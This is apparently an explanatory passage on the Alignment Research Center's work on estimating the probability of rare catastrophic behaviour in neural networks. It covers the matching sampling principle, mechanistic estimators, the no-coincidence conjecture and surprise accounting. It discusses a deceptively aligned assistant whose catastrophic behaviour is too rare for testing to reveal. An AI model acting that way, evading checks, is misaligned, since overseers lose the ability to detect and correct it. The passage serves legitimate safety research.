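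Clipping the estimate at 0 would hide the problem but sacrifice other properties we might want. One is linearity, which requires the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of the estimates with one input fixed at 0 and with it fixed at 1. Another is respect for proofs, which requires the estimates to satisfy any linear bound on the probabilities if the estimator is given a proof of it. Neyman gives an efficient algorithm with both properties. He also proves that no efficient algorithm can have both and always return a number between 0 and 1, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. So an estimator that can't compute exact answers efficiently may also have to give up some ordinary rules of probability.

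### What selection does to the estimate

The Alignment Research Center uses these formulas as an analogy for an AI system M that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-CNF, F. Computing the exact probability of catastrophe is infeasible. If F is a random member of the family, the family average is a reasonable estimate. But if training selected F for being easy to satisfy, that estimate could be badly wrong.

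A larger example, with invented numbers, shows how wrong the independence estimate can be. Suppose F has 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses. The estimate is (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. Almost every formula of this kind has no satisfying assignment, so the average comes from the very few that do have one.

Now suppose somebody picks a secret assignment at random, then writes random clauses, keeping only those the assignment satisfies, until there are 1,000. The formula looks much like the other one, and the independence estimate is still 10⁻⁵⁸. But the secret assignment always satisfies the formula, so p is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁷.

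We can correct the estimate if we know the recipe used to choose F, even without finding the secret assignment. Averaging over all the formulas this recipe could produce gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, which changes the estimate by 28 orders of magnitude. The calculation takes only a few lines and doesn't require solving any hard instances of 3-SAT.

The same issue affects estimates about SHA-256. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input makes it output 256 zeros. Treating its operations as independent gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each input, and so about a 63% chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs works. This estimate is sensible unless the designers built in such an input, in which case it would be wrong for the same reason as the estimate for the formula with a secret solution.

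Trained neural networks are also the result of selection. An estimator that treated their weights as random ignored this, so it gave both engineering assistants the same number. The average over random networks is a fair estimate before training, but training selects a very unusual one.

ARC aims for estimates that are competitive with the training process because, once an estimate uses all the information that training used to select the weights, the network is again a typical member of its reference class. ARC treats training as an existence proof that a process can hold that information with no more compute than training takes.

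The recipe for the formula with a secret solution fits in one sentence, whereas a training run makes a huge number of small updates, each depending on the data and the current weights. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the average over all the networks that a given run could have produced. A developer could repeat the run with different random starting weights and test every copy, but that would be sampling again, and it would miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

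This aim is also weaker than accuracy. Suppose a random formula F happens to have one satisfying assignment. An estimator that uses everything about how F was chosen will still return the average for random formulas, because the selection process gives no evidence that F has a solution. ARC can accept this error because its safety argument is about deliberate catastrophes. An accidental flaw could still cause harm, and a fully competitive estimate might not reveal it.

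### Why modelling one layer at a time fails

A natural way to build an estimator for a network is to track the distribution of its activations from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center describes a general version of this method. The estimator starts with the input distribution D and a simplified description of how the first layer's activations vary. It uses each layer's description to work out the next, and uses the last one to estimate the probability that the catastrophe detector returns 1. In the simplest version, each description is a Gaussian with means and covariances matched to those of the layer's output.

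These descriptions are approximate. Suppose an activation follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then passes through a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. The result has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation puts about 25% of its probability below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

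Better descriptions could reduce errors of this kind, but ARC gives two examples of errors that better descriptions of single layers would not fix. One involves the network from earlier, which computes h(x) twice and outputs 1 if the results agree, as they always do. Because h is pseudorandom, the estimator can't describe how the first result depends on x and records it as a fair coin flip. It then treats the second result as an independent flip and returns 0.5.

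A single mistake of this kind only halves the estimate, but when there are several, their effects multiply. If a network made 40 such checks with 40 different functions, and acted catastrophically only when all of them passed, the estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², even though the network would act catastrophically on every input.

This example rules out any method that summarises each layer without keeping track of how the network computed it. Such a method treats its errors at different layers as unrelated, when they may all have the same source. The estimator therefore has to model all the layers together. Here, that means noticing that both layers compute h and using a single coin flip for both results, which gives the correct answer of 1.

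ARC's other example shows why the obvious way to do that, using one joint probability distribution over all the network's activations, also fails. Some sets of activations are consistent, meaning that a real input would produce them, and others are impossible. A distribution that includes impossible sets gives wrong estimates when a network checks its own work. For example, a network might act catastrophically only if the output of a ReLU were negative. A ReLU's output is never negative, but an estimator using the Gaussian above would put the probability at 25%.

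Suppose instead that the distribution includes only consistent sets. Each set then comes from a real input, so the estimate is the exact catastrophe probability for some distribution of inputs. But this restriction prevents the estimator from representing uncertainty about facts that it lacks the resources to check.

To show this, ARC considers functions that take one of N possible inputs and return 0 or 1. Half of them return 0 on every input, and the other half return 1 on exactly one input. Telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard, as it probably is for a suitable collection of 3-CNFs. For a function drawn at random from this collection, the reasonable estimate of the probability that it returns 1 on a random input is 1/(2N), halfway between 0 and 1/N.

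A function that always returns 0 has no consistent set of activations that ends in a 1, so every consistent distribution gives it an estimate of 0. To return anything higher for other functions, the estimator would have to determine that a 1 is possible, which it can't do. It must therefore return 0 in nearly every case, including for functions that do have a catastrophic input. The example rules out an estimator restricted to activations the network could really have.

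ARC concludes that a good estimate probably won't come from any distribution over activations. An estimator might instead track only certain averages, such as the mean of each activation and of the products of pairs. These averages could contradict one another without the estimator detecting it. For instance, it might estimate that each pair among three yes-or-no values differs 80% of the time, although at most two of the three pairs can differ at once. It would keep using these averages until someone pointed out the contradiction, and then correct them. ARC cites the sum-of-squares algorithm, from optimisation theory, as an example of what such a procedure might look like.

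## What would show that an estimator is good enough?

A procedure that keeps revising its estimates needs a test of whether they are good. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses sampling as its benchmark, and its matching sampling principle defines what an estimator must achieve to pass.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture concerns a function M_θ, where M is an architecture (such as a neural network design) and θ is a setting of its weights. Here M_θ includes the catastrophe detector. It takes an input x of random bits and returns a number, for example 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The first part of M_θ can be a program that turns the random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. The goal is to estimate the average of M_θ(x) over all x.

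Sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of 1/N times the variance of M_θ(x). If we write ε² for 1/N, a budget of a million runs corresponds to ε = 0.001. The Alignment Research Center first states the matching sampling principle roughly as follows:

- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the length of θ.
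- For every tolerance ε above 0, G takes θ, π and ε and returns an estimate such that:
  - G runs in at most a constant times the time that 1/ε² runs of M_θ would take;
  - the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x);
  - G is mechanistic.

The order of these statements matters. G has to work for every setting of the weights, including one chosen by an adversary, but it can receive a different explanation for each setting. The same explanation then has to work for every budget.

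ARC limits the length of the explanation π partly because it hopes to build π alongside training, which would be too slow if π were much larger than the network. It also thinks a longer explanation should never be necessary, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its description could hold.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

This first version has a loophole. The explanation could contain the average of M_θ(x), and G could copy it out. That would meet the conditions on time and error without describing the network's structure.

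ARC closes the loophole by giving M_θ a second input, c, which it calls the context. Somebody fixes π, then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The condition on error becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. To cheat now, π would have to list an answer for every context. With contexts of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many for an explanation the size of any real network. (With contexts of ten bits there are only 1,024, which would fit easily, so the remedy works only when there are many contexts.)

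The condition averages over contexts because nobody could expect G to succeed on all of them. A context c might encode a program for M_θ to run, and that program's behaviour might be very hard to predict. The explanation was fixed before anyone chose c, so it can't help with that program.

ARC endorses this second version, and a special case shows how strong it is. Let M be a universal computer that treats θ as a program and stops it after a million steps. Under the principle, a single estimator can handle every such program if given a suitable explanation. Solving this case would solve all the others, because a program can imitate any architecture. If the program is the context instead, G has no explanation and must find any structure by itself. ARC describes the claim that G can do this as arguably bold.

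The principle doesn't require G to check that π is true. Suppose that each setting of a 1,000-bit θ gave an unrelated random function with outputs of 0 and 1, and that somebody searched all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings for the one whose average was furthest from one half. That average would be about 37 standard deviations from one half. No short argument could prove this, since the function has no structure that would account for it, but ARC allows π to include it anyway. If G had to verify its explanations, ARC would want to multiply its time limit by the length of θ, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion weights.

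An estimate can therefore be no more trustworthy than the process that produced the explanation π. A developer who received π from an unknown source would have no assurance. In the train-and-explain version, where a known procedure produces π during training, the guarantee holds on average over the explanations that procedure produces.

### What counts as mechanistic

Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, on average over its random draws. The requirement that G be mechanistic makes the principle a real conjecture. Hilton says ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases as mechanistic or not, but can't yet write a definition that would let anyone else do the same.

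ARC explains the idea with a test. Suppose that π contains only a simple argument that the average of M_θ(x) is 0. G then runs M_θ on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would treat those inputs as typical and return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in the input, because G has checked only those 100 inputs and nothing in π indicates that the others behave the same way. With 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

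The answer of 0.0001 looks absurd if M_θ really does return 1 on every input. ARC thinks there must then be a short explanation for this, and that G should return 1 once it has that explanation. Sampling lets us infer that there must be some reason for the run of 1s without finding it, but a mechanistic estimator needs the reason itself.

*Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* gives a small example of how such an estimate should change. The task is to estimate the sum of 20 digits: the sixth digit after the decimal point in each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5, or 90.5. A sampler using only this digit would return 20 × 5, or 100.

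A larger example uses the Liouville function λ(i) from number theory, which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. Since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, λ(12) is −1. The Alignment Research Center asks for the average of λ(i) over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1. A sampler divides the difference of 40 by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can treat the values as unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the unchecked numbers contribute 0. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004.

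If that presumption is right, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. The average of a billion unrelated values of ±1 is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, while the typical error of 1,000 samples is about 0.03, a thousand times larger. Number theorists have proved that the average tends to 0 as more values are included, but nobody has proved that the values are unrelated in the sense this argument needs. If they are related, the estimate could be very poor. ARC accepts this, but holds that there would then be an argument showing the relation, which G could use as advice.

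A mechanistic estimator can make random choices, but it can't generalise from samples, even ones drawn from a description of a network's layer that it has worked out itself. G could pick its 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, because it would use chance only to decide where to look.

### Why a mechanistic estimator should keep up

Sampling is hard to beat because random inputs are usually representative. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose true average output is about 0.49, though a simple argument gives 0.5. Sampling will reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs, when its typical error is 0.005. A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to use sampling to detect it.

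But the circuit has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If it behaved like a random function of all 100 bits, its average would be far closer to 0.5 than 0.49 is, so something in its structure must account for the gap. Perhaps different gates share an input, as in the small logic circuit described earlier. Given an explanation that describes the shared input, G could correct its estimate without running the circuit.

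Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output. The circuit then has 1,024 cases, and an average of 0.49 means that about 502 of them return 1. That count needs no further explanation, since it is well within the normal range for 1,024 coin flips. The explanation given to G is that the other 90 bits don't matter, so G runs the circuit once for each case and gets the exact answer.

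Suppose that the budget allows only 512 runs. G can check 512 cases and presume that the other 512 split evenly. Each unchecked output then has a variance of 1/4, so the squared error of the estimated average is

512 × (1/4) / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

For 512 random samples, the squared error is (1/4)/512, or about 0.00049. The mechanistic estimate has a quarter of that squared error, so its typical error is 0.011 instead of 0.022.

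| Runs | Squared error of sampling | Squared error of checking cases and presuming the rest even |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 960 | 0.00026 | 0.000015 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

If G can check a fraction f of cases, its squared error is f(1 − f) times that of sampling. This ratio is at most a quarter, which it reaches when f is one half. In this example, understanding the circuit therefore helps least with a budget of 512 runs.

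ARC wants to do much better than sampling, but it states the principle in terms of matching sampling because some functions contain a lot of detail that no explanation could shorten. For some budgets, an estimator can only check as much of that detail as the budget allows, so its advantage over sampling is modest.

### The gap at rare events

A program that always prints 0 can match sampling on rare events, and the error bound shows how rare they have to be. Suppose that M_θ returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so that its variance is p(1 − p). The program's squared error is p². This is within the permitted ε²p(1 − p) whenever

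p ≤ ε²/(1 + ε²),

which is almost the same as p ≤ ε². With a budget of a million runs, printing 0 is good enough for any event rarer than about one in a million. It would therefore pass for both engineering assistants from the earlier example, although one of them is deceptively aligned. Adding contexts makes no difference if the event is this rare in every context.

The program that always prints 0 does fail eventually, because the principle covers every value of ε. For the deceptive assistant, whose catastrophe probability is 10⁻¹² on test inputs, the program fails only at budgets above about a trillion runs, where sampling would start to reveal the behaviour too. The bound on error therefore guarantees nothing about events too rare to sample, which are the ones a safety argument needs to estimate.

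ARC answers that an estimator that uses structure should do far better than the bound requires. In its example of the detector with three unrelated one-in-a-million conditions, roughly 3 million runs gave an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

That number of runs is only an order-of-magnitude figure. In a million runs, a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring. With a separate million runs for each condition, about three attempts in four would miss at least one condition and give an estimate of 0. Measuring each rate to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, or 300 million in total, and the product is then typically off by about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy, which is still about 100 billion times as many, so the correction doesn't weaken the argument.

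The example is only partly mechanistic, however, since it measures each condition's rate by sampling. It shows that knowing the structure is valuable, but not that every estimator which matches sampling will use that structure for rare events. An estimator could ignore the three conditions, print 0 and stay within the bound. If anything rules this out, it is the requirement that G be mechanistic, because there is no reason for an estimator that deduces its answer from the structure to print 0 once it has taken the conditions into account. Using the structure for rare events is the most important property for safety, and it therefore depends on "mechanistic", the one term that ARC hasn't defined.

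Changing the measure of error wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The ratio score used by Wu and Hilton gives an estimate of 0 an infinite penalty if p is above 0, so it would expose a program that always prints 0. But sampling would nearly always get the same infinite penalty, so sampling would be useless as a benchmark. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* provides some evidence for ARC's expectation, reporting an advantage over sampling in random networks that grows as the event gets rarer.

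### Cleverer samplers

Simple Monte Carlo is also a weak baseline. Statisticians have better methods, such as importance sampling, and a mechanistic estimator that beat only simple Monte Carlo might have no practical use. In the circuit with 1,024 cases, only ten bits matter, and a sampler that used this fact could avoid testing any case twice. At 512 runs, this would halve its squared error to about 0.00024, reducing the mechanistic estimate's advantage from a factor of four to a factor of two.

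Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture require a mechanistic estimator to beat every sampling method. Neyman argues that this almost follows from the principle as it stands. A clever sampler is a program that takes random bits and returns a number, so we can treat it as a new architecture M′ whose input is those bits. If the sampler is unbiased, M′ has the same average as the original function. Under the principle, some mechanistic estimator then takes about as long as one run of M′ and has a squared error no larger than the variance of M′, so it does at least as well as the sampler.

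Intuitively, a clever sampler gets its advantage from structure in the function, and a mechanistic estimator can use the same structure. ARC uses a similar construction to remove the tolerance ε from the principle. It defines an architecture that runs M_θ on m inputs and averages the results, so the sample size is part of the function.

Neither argument is quite a proof. According to the principle, each architecture has an estimator, but every new sampler and every new value of m counts as a new architecture and might need a new estimator. A complete argument would need one estimator that works for all of them.

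Neyman's argument also closes part of the gap for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability p of one in a billion. An importance sampler changes the inputs so that the catastrophe occurs half the time, and gives each occurrence a weight of 2p to compensate. The variance of one draw is then p², and the variance of the average of 100 draws is p²/100. If M′ is the program that averages those 100 draws, an estimator needs a squared error of at most p²/100 to match it, so its estimate must typically be within 10% of p. Printing 0 fails because its squared error is p².

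This works only if a good importance sampler exists for the event. When a system reacts to a cue that nobody knows how to produce, a developer has no such sampler to compare the estimator with, and an estimate of 0 again satisfies the bound.

### Does an explanation always exist?

The principle assumes that any deviation from a naive estimate has an explanation that someone could write down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases this assumption on a broader idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, which it describes in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some statements that they can't prove. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, but nearly everyone believes it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were a reason for it, and there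 is no sign of one. His no-coincidence principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

Whether a coincidence is outrageous depends partly on how many places one could occur. Hilton points out that ten bits are enough to specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by chance alone. The principle applies when coincidences are much more common than this kind of counting predicts.

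ARC's formal version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, is about reversible circuits. Every gate in these circuits can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. A circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output also ending in n zeros.

To see why P would be a coincidence, take n = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if C behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We should therefore expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of finding none is roughly

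(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have P for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so its outputs can never end in zeros when its inputs do.

The conjecture says that there is an efficient checking program V, which reads a circuit and an explanation and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short explanation makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does. ("Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

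The remaining 1% leaves room for explanations that are not proofs. Consider a circuit that passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. There are now only 2ⁿ separate chances for the unwanted output, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of P is about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it may have to accept the others too, because it may have no way to distinguish them. The explanation shows why P would be unsurprising in such a circuit, but it does not show that P is true.

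If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, V would have to be a perfect checker, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every formula with no satisfying assignment would then have a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC avoids asserting this by letting V make some mistakes. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture would imply arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

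ARC first tried simpler statements, including one about ordinary circuits that return 1 on every input. But many natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so there would be no coincidence to explain. V could also succeed without an explanation by testing a few random inputs. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits avoid both problems, but it would revise the statement if somebody found another trivial checker.

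### What is proved

Nobody has proved or refuted the computational conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having P by pure luck. Even so, researchers might find a particular V that seems to work.

A refutation would also be awkward, because anyone who presented a circuit with P and no explanation would have to show that it has P, and that demonstration might serve as the explanation. Neyman replies that a refutation need not produce a specific circuit, since a mathematician might instead prove that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying which.

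Experiments offer only slight support. Neyman reports that ARC tried small reversible circuits and could tell from looking at them why they satisfied P. Small circuits have little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

The claim that P is rare among random circuits has better support. Hilton called it very likely true, and said that if it were false, ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, treat the rarity as established because Gay and colleagues have proved that a random reversible circuit's outputs are nearly independent. Near-independence between pairs of outputs is enough to show that P's probability is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is far weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it is below 1% when n is 7 or more.

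To find a version of the conjecture for neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson asked when a random network behaves like a random function. They measured the correlation k between a network's internal values on two inputs, and calculated how it changes from layer to layer. For a very wide network, the next layer's correlation is a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on, with weights that depend on the activation function (the operation each neuron applies). The weight on 1 is the squared mean of the activation function divided by its mean square, with both means taken over inputs that follow a bell curve. If that weight is above 0, the network's internal values become correlated even when the two inputs are unrelated.

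ReLU outputs have a positive mean, so in a deep random ReLU network, different inputs give similar outputs. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.40 from every ReLU output makes the mean 0 and reverses the effect, so that a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and approaches 0 as layers are added.

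Dunbar and Aaronson prove that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has a mean of 0. The proof relies on an approximation from physics that ignores some small effects of finite width. The proof also gives a weaker kind of independence than reversible circuits have, because the dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the network's size. Making it exponentially small may require an exponentially wide network.

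Their version of the conjecture is a proposal, and they say they are agnostic about whether it is true. It concerns networks that take n numbers as input, each −1 or +1, and give n outputs. The property to explain is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As printed, though, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none. V would have to accept an explanation for each of those networks, which contradicts the demand that 99% of random networks have no acceptable explanation. The property would be rare if it required only that no input make a fixed half of the outputs all negative. For n = 20, we would then expect 1,024 inputs that do so, as in the example with reversible circuits.

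Even a proof of the original conjecture would not establish the matching sampling principle, because the conjecture covers only a yes-or-no verdict on one property of random-looking circuits, while the principle requires numerical estimates for every architecture within strict time limits. The explanations that satisfy V might also not describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense. ARC values the conjecture mainly as a test of its belief that surprising behaviour always has a reason. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture proved false for reasons that bear on this belief.

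### How complete is an explanation?

Even if explanations always exist, a researcher who has one needs to know whether it leaves anything out. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a measure. It counts surprise in bits, where an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, an event with probability 1/4 carries two, and so on. The total is

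total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the choices that turned out right for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation. An explanation is better when the two add up to less.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. Trying all 256 possible inputs shows that the output is always TRUE. Without an explanation, each result carries one bit of surprise, like a coin flip, for a total of 256 bits.

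First, the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Recording this takes one bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND, and reduces the surprise of each result from 1 bit to about 0.415. Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which makes the halves tend to disagree. Recording the pattern takes 15 more bits and raises the estimated chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%, so the total barely changes. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Recording this takes 7 bits, and together with the NOT pattern it means that the two halves always output opposite values. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

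| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

We can also use the measure to decide when to stop looking. If the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. Here the circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other as its exact opposite, so there was nothing more to find, except by coincidence. For a trained network, the corresponding quantity is the amount of selection applied during training, and an explanation that accounted for all of it would provide what an estimate needs to be competitive with the training process.

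An explanation of this kind can also cover cases that nobody has tested. If the researcher had tried only 100 of the 256 inputs, the full explanation would still take 23 bits, while the one that mentions only the OR gate would take about 42.5. The full explanation would have the lower total, and it also covers the other 156 inputs without testing them. After 20 tests, however, the OR explanation would take only about 9 bits. The full explanation has the lower total only from about 53 tests. A low total therefore helps show which structure is worth recording, but after only a few tests it can favour an explanation that misses most of the structure.

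The totals also depend on the reference class. Recording that the final gate is an OR takes one bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities. There are 16 gates with two inputs, and if the designer could have used any of them, it would take four bits. The choice of reference class hardly matters for a small circuit, but a neural network has no obvious list of the parts it could have had.

Hilton says ARC made some progress with bits of surprise but found it hard to explain exactly why an explanation needed to meet that particular standard. Under the matching sampling principle, an explanation is good if it lets an estimator make good estimates. Surprise accounting may still be useful for finding such explanations, because a program can search for the one with the lowest total surprise. In 2024, ARC proposed running that search in parallel with training, using gradient descent.

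## Can the explanation be found for about the cost of training?

ARC's main reason for thinking that such a search could be affordable is an argument about training itself:

1. A trained network differs from a random one because training selected its weights.
2. All the information behind that selection passed through the training process, as starting weights, examples and updates.
3. So a process that costs no more than training can hold all of that information, because training is such a process.
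4. A second process could therefore run beside training. It would start with an estimate that treats the weights as random, and revise it after each update until it reflected everything that shaped the finished network.

The Alignment Research Center calls training an "existence proof", which is the third step, and presents the fourth as a hope.

The starting estimate is easy to justify because the weights are random before the first update. Suppose a later update adds a second feature for the same cue. In the earlier example, this change made a danger of one in 10¹² look like one in 10²⁴. A process that followed the update could record the relation between the two features as it formed.

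### A record is not yet an explanation

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The code, data and random seed of a training run determine its result, at least on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly. A program could therefore hold the whole history of the selection by saving these inputs, with almost no computation. But an estimator that received them could only repeat the run, and would end up with the weights it already had.

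Nobody can do for a training run what a few lines of arithmetic did for the earlier formula with a secret solution. Training also doesn't produce an explanation of why an update helps. Gradient descent measures the error on a batch of examples and moves each weight in the direction that reduces it. The parallel process would have to supply the explanation about as fast as training makes the update.

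ARC has regarded this as a weak point for years. ARC's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three challenges: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a behaviour occurs because of a particular explanation. It describes finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple, intuitive argument that it should be feasible. Elsewhere ARC is more hopeful, arguing that finding an explanation is a well-posed search problem once "explanation" is formally defined.

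Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the "much riskier bet" that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His evidence comes from the history of mathematics, in which people found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviour, so he hopes that it can find the explanations too. If people wrote a chess program by hand, he expects that they would have to write the explanation as well, and he conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

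This history is better evidence that explanations are eventually found than that finding them takes little work. Someone can notice a pattern in a table of numbers in an afternoon, but explaining it can take decades. A method that had to keep pace with training would fail if many explanations took that long.

### The train-and-explain version

The base form of the matching sampling principle promises only that a suitable explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center therefore states a second form, the train-and-explain version, in which an algorithm has to produce the explanation:

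- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into weights T(s), there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation E(s). E takes at most a constant times as long as T.
- For every tolerance ε above 0, G is mechanistic, keeps to the same time limit as in the base form, and satisfies

average of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − true value)² ≤ ε² × average of Var_x[M_T(s)(c, x)].

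Both averages are over random contexts c and random seeds s, and the true value is the network's average output over inputs x in that context. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the random choice of examples at each step. Since E reads the same seed as T, it can follow training step by step and build the explanation as T builds the network. The base form is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E can choose the most helpful explanation. ARC expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can work within the same limit.

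G comes before T in the list, so a single estimator has to use explanations from every way of training that architecture. E comes after T, so it can be tailored to T. Even if the statement is true and a suitable E exists, a developer may not know how to write it, which leaves a smaller version of the original problem. ARC hopes that E can be a general optimiser, such as gradient descent, which would improve the explanation according to some score. Christiano's optimism is conditional on knowing how to set up that search, and ARC doesn't know how yet.

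Averaging over seeds also weakens the guarantee for any one run. In an invented example, 999 out of 1,000 training runs produce a model that triggers the catastrophe detector on 1% of inputs, all of them false alarms. The remaining run produces a model that triggers it on 4%. With a budget of 10,000 runs of the network, an estimator could return 1% for every model and still meet the bound, because the bound averages its one large error with 999 exact answers. Running the odd model on 10,000 sampled inputs would reveal the difference, with about 400 alarms instead of 100. A developer who trains a single large model needs the estimate to be right for that model, and dangerous aims might well appear in only a few runs.

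### What the extra cost could be

If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice the compute of training alone. The Alignment Research Center calls this an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the principle allows E to take any constant multiple of T's time. If a training run costs $500 million, a constant of 1 would add $500 million and a constant of 20 would add $10 billion. A company under pressure from competitors might accept only the smaller cost.

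The length of the explanation affects the constant. If π had to be ten times as long as the weights, each step of improving it would probably take about ten times as much compute as a step of training.

A running time that grew faster than training's would be a bigger problem than a large constant factor. If E needed T's time raised to the power 1.2, it would take 100,000 times as long as T for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and the ratio would increase with larger models. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

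The 100% also covers only finding the explanation. ARC wants to train the model against the estimate, and computing each estimate takes time too. Suppose that training consists of a million updates of 1,000 examples each, and that training on one example takes about as much compute as running the network three times. Training then takes about as much compute as running the network 3 billion times. If each estimate took as much compute as a million runs of the network, computing one at every update would take over 300 times as much compute as training. Computing one every 1,000 updates would take about a third as much compute as training, but the model could change a good deal between estimates.

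### Why the finished weights may not be enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that studying the finished weights after training can work in general, although it would be much more convenient. Its reason is the scrambled programs described earlier, whose code, as ARC describes it, reveals no more than their behaviour does. The exact guarantee of the technique, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is a little weaker. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from, so any difference in how the two worked is hidden.

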